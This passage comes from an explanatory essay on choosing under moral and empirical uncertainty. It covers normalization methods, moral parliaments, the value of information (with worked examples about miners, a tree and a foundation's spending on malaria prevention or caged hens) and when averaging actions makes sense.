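That reversal depends on which decisions the agent uses to set the scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes narrow methods, which rescale the theories for each decision, from broad ones, which rescale them once over all the decisions the agent might face. The table uses a narrow method. The paper favours broad methods because narrow ones can produce cyclic rankings and cannot treat one decision as more important than another. It acknowledges that broad methods are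 much harder to apply.

With a broad method, A wins only if theory 2's values typically spread more than about ten times as widely as theory 1's. A theory that assigns numbers like −10,000 to everything would lose its control over the decision, while a theory that assigns them only to rare disasters would keep it. That seems a better answer than either of the simple ones. Such methods aim to give theories with equal credence equal influence, and the paper raises the objection that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly.

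In the parliament, the outcome depends on which other decisions are on the agenda. If the high-stakes choice is the only one, negotiation changes nothing, because with two options any gain for one theory is a loss for the other. If the theories also disagree about other decisions, in each of which theory 1 has 10 points at stake, theory 2's single delegate can trade its vote on one of those for one vote for B, and theory 1 loses nothing on balance. High stakes give a theory a reason to trade, but its credence limits how many votes it can offer. Theory 2 has only one vote per decision, so it would need 99 such trades to be certain of B.

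Every procedure probably has some drawback in such cases. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty is reckless about small chances of enormous stakes, too timid, or intransitive across choices.

However, giving rare cases extra weight can be useful in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained in simulated levels where a proxy goal and the true goal usually called for the same behaviour. In one environment, when only 1% of the levels distinguished the goals, agents trained on ordinary random levels learned the wrong one. Methods that concentrated training on levels with high regret avoided this. A policy with the best average should handle the rare levels correctly too, so the result does not count against averaging as a standard. The result suggests that ordinary training gave the agents too little practice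 on those levels to find that policy.

### Finding out first

Everything in the table assumes that the agent must act on its present credences, but it can often investigate first. The *value of perfect information* is the expected value of choosing after learning which hypothesis is true, minus the expected value of the best choice now:

$$\sum_i p_iV_i(a_i)-\max_a W(a).$$

Learning the truth before acting is worth 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 at the tree and 100 − 90 = 10 lives for the miners. In the high-stakes example, an agent that knew the truth would choose A under theory 1 and B under theory 2, for an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9, compared with 0 for choosing B now. An agent should give up at most these amounts to learn the truth, and it may need to give up far less. Asking the passenger takes almost no effort, and the probe in the control problem lost 1 point and saved about 100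 at every later step.

A good hedge makes information less valuable. If the rescuer had to block one shaft or the other, knowing where the miners were would be worth 49 lives instead of 10. Under some procedures, an agent also overlooks the value of information. An agent that treats its most likely hypothesis as certain has no reason to seek more information. One that follows maximin would give up nothing for information in the high-stakes example, because its worst result is 0 with or without it.

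Real information is usually imperfect. The next table gives its value to an agent that averages values, if the source errs equally often whichever hypothesis is true:

| Source is right | Tree | Miners | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.6 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 95% of the time | 1.4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 90% of the time | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Information is worth something only if it might change the choice. If reports are 90% reliable, a report that the miners are in shaft A raises the rescuer's credence in A to 0.904, just above the 0.9 needed to give up the hedge. A report that they are in shaft B raises the credence in B only to 0.896, so the rescuer still hedges. In the high-stakes example, a report in favour of theory 1 lowers the credence in theory 2 from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 890. This doesn't change the choice, because option A becomes better only below about 1 in 1,000.

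MacAskill and colleagues apply the same calculation to ethics. The head of a foundation can spend $10 million on preventing malaria, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy life, or on campaigns to get hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that better conditions for hens have no moral value. If they do matter, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years of healthy human life, so their expected value is 38,000 years and she should choose malaria prevention. But perfect moral information would have a 1% chance of leading her to switch to the campaigns, which would then be worth 3.7 million years more than malaria prevention. The information is therefore worth 0.01 × 3.7 million, or 37,000 years, which malaria prevention could provide for $3.7 million.

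She cannot get perfect moral information, though. A passenger can name a preferred side and rescuers can listen at the shafts, but no comparable test settles whether a hen's welfare matters. She can read the philosophical literature, which is worth about $2.3 million if she thinks it is right 90% of the time and about $0.3 million if she thinks it is right 75% of the time. At 70% it is worth nothing, because even a conclusion in favour of the hens would not change her decision.

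These percentages are also hard to estimate. Nobody can check philosophers' past verdicts against the correct answers, as they could check a weather forecaster's predictions. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people look at how often studying ethics has changed their minds, and by how much. They report Tarsney's objection that such changes may be a sign of overconfidence, and reply that people also resist changing their minds when they should. Both may be true, so it is still just as uncertain how reliable moral argument is.

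The value of moral information also depends on the scale that connects the theories. In the high-stakes example, the value is 9.9 points, or 99% of what theory 1 has at stake. After variance normalisation, the agent already prefers A, and learning which theory is true would add only 0.02, or 1% of the gap between the options. An agent that cannot compare the theories therefore doesn't know how much study the question deserves.

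### What the choice of procedure depends on

Averaging actions is worth considering only if the good actions form a connected set. In the tree problem they form two separate sets. Even a connected set may be curved, like the stabilising gains of some controllers, and then it can contain two actions but not their midpoint. An agent can check for this by evaluating the mean before executing it. But an agent that can do that can usually evaluate the alternatives too, and choosing the best of all these actions will be at least as good as choosing the mean, by its own estimates.

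A shared scale of value matters less in some problems than in others. If the two hypotheses about the miners were moral theories with no agreed exchange rate, blocking neither shaft would still have the highest average if one unit of value under the second were worth between about 0.12 and 9.4 units under the first. In the high-stakes example, averaging favours B whenever a unit under theory 2 is worth more than about a tenth of a unit under theory 1. An agent that considers much smaller rates plausible has to normalise, bargain or commit, and those procedures mostly lead to A.

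Repeating a choice spreads the risk only if the uncertain fact varies between occasions. Rescuers who deal with many floods will find miners in different shafts, so their average results will approach the expected numbers. But a true moral theory is true on every occasion, so an agent that chooses A a thousand times ends up 10,000 points ahead under theory 1 or 10 million behind under theory 2. When the fact stays fixed, repetition does make information more valuable, because one answer serves all the later choices. For a passenger who will pass the tree 100 times, knowing the preferred side is worth 160 points.

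An agent can learn by making mistakes if it can recover from them. If it passes the tree on the wrong side, it loses 4 points once and learns from the passenger's complaint which side to take on every later trip. An agent that blocks the wrong shaft also learns where the miners were, but only after they have drowned.
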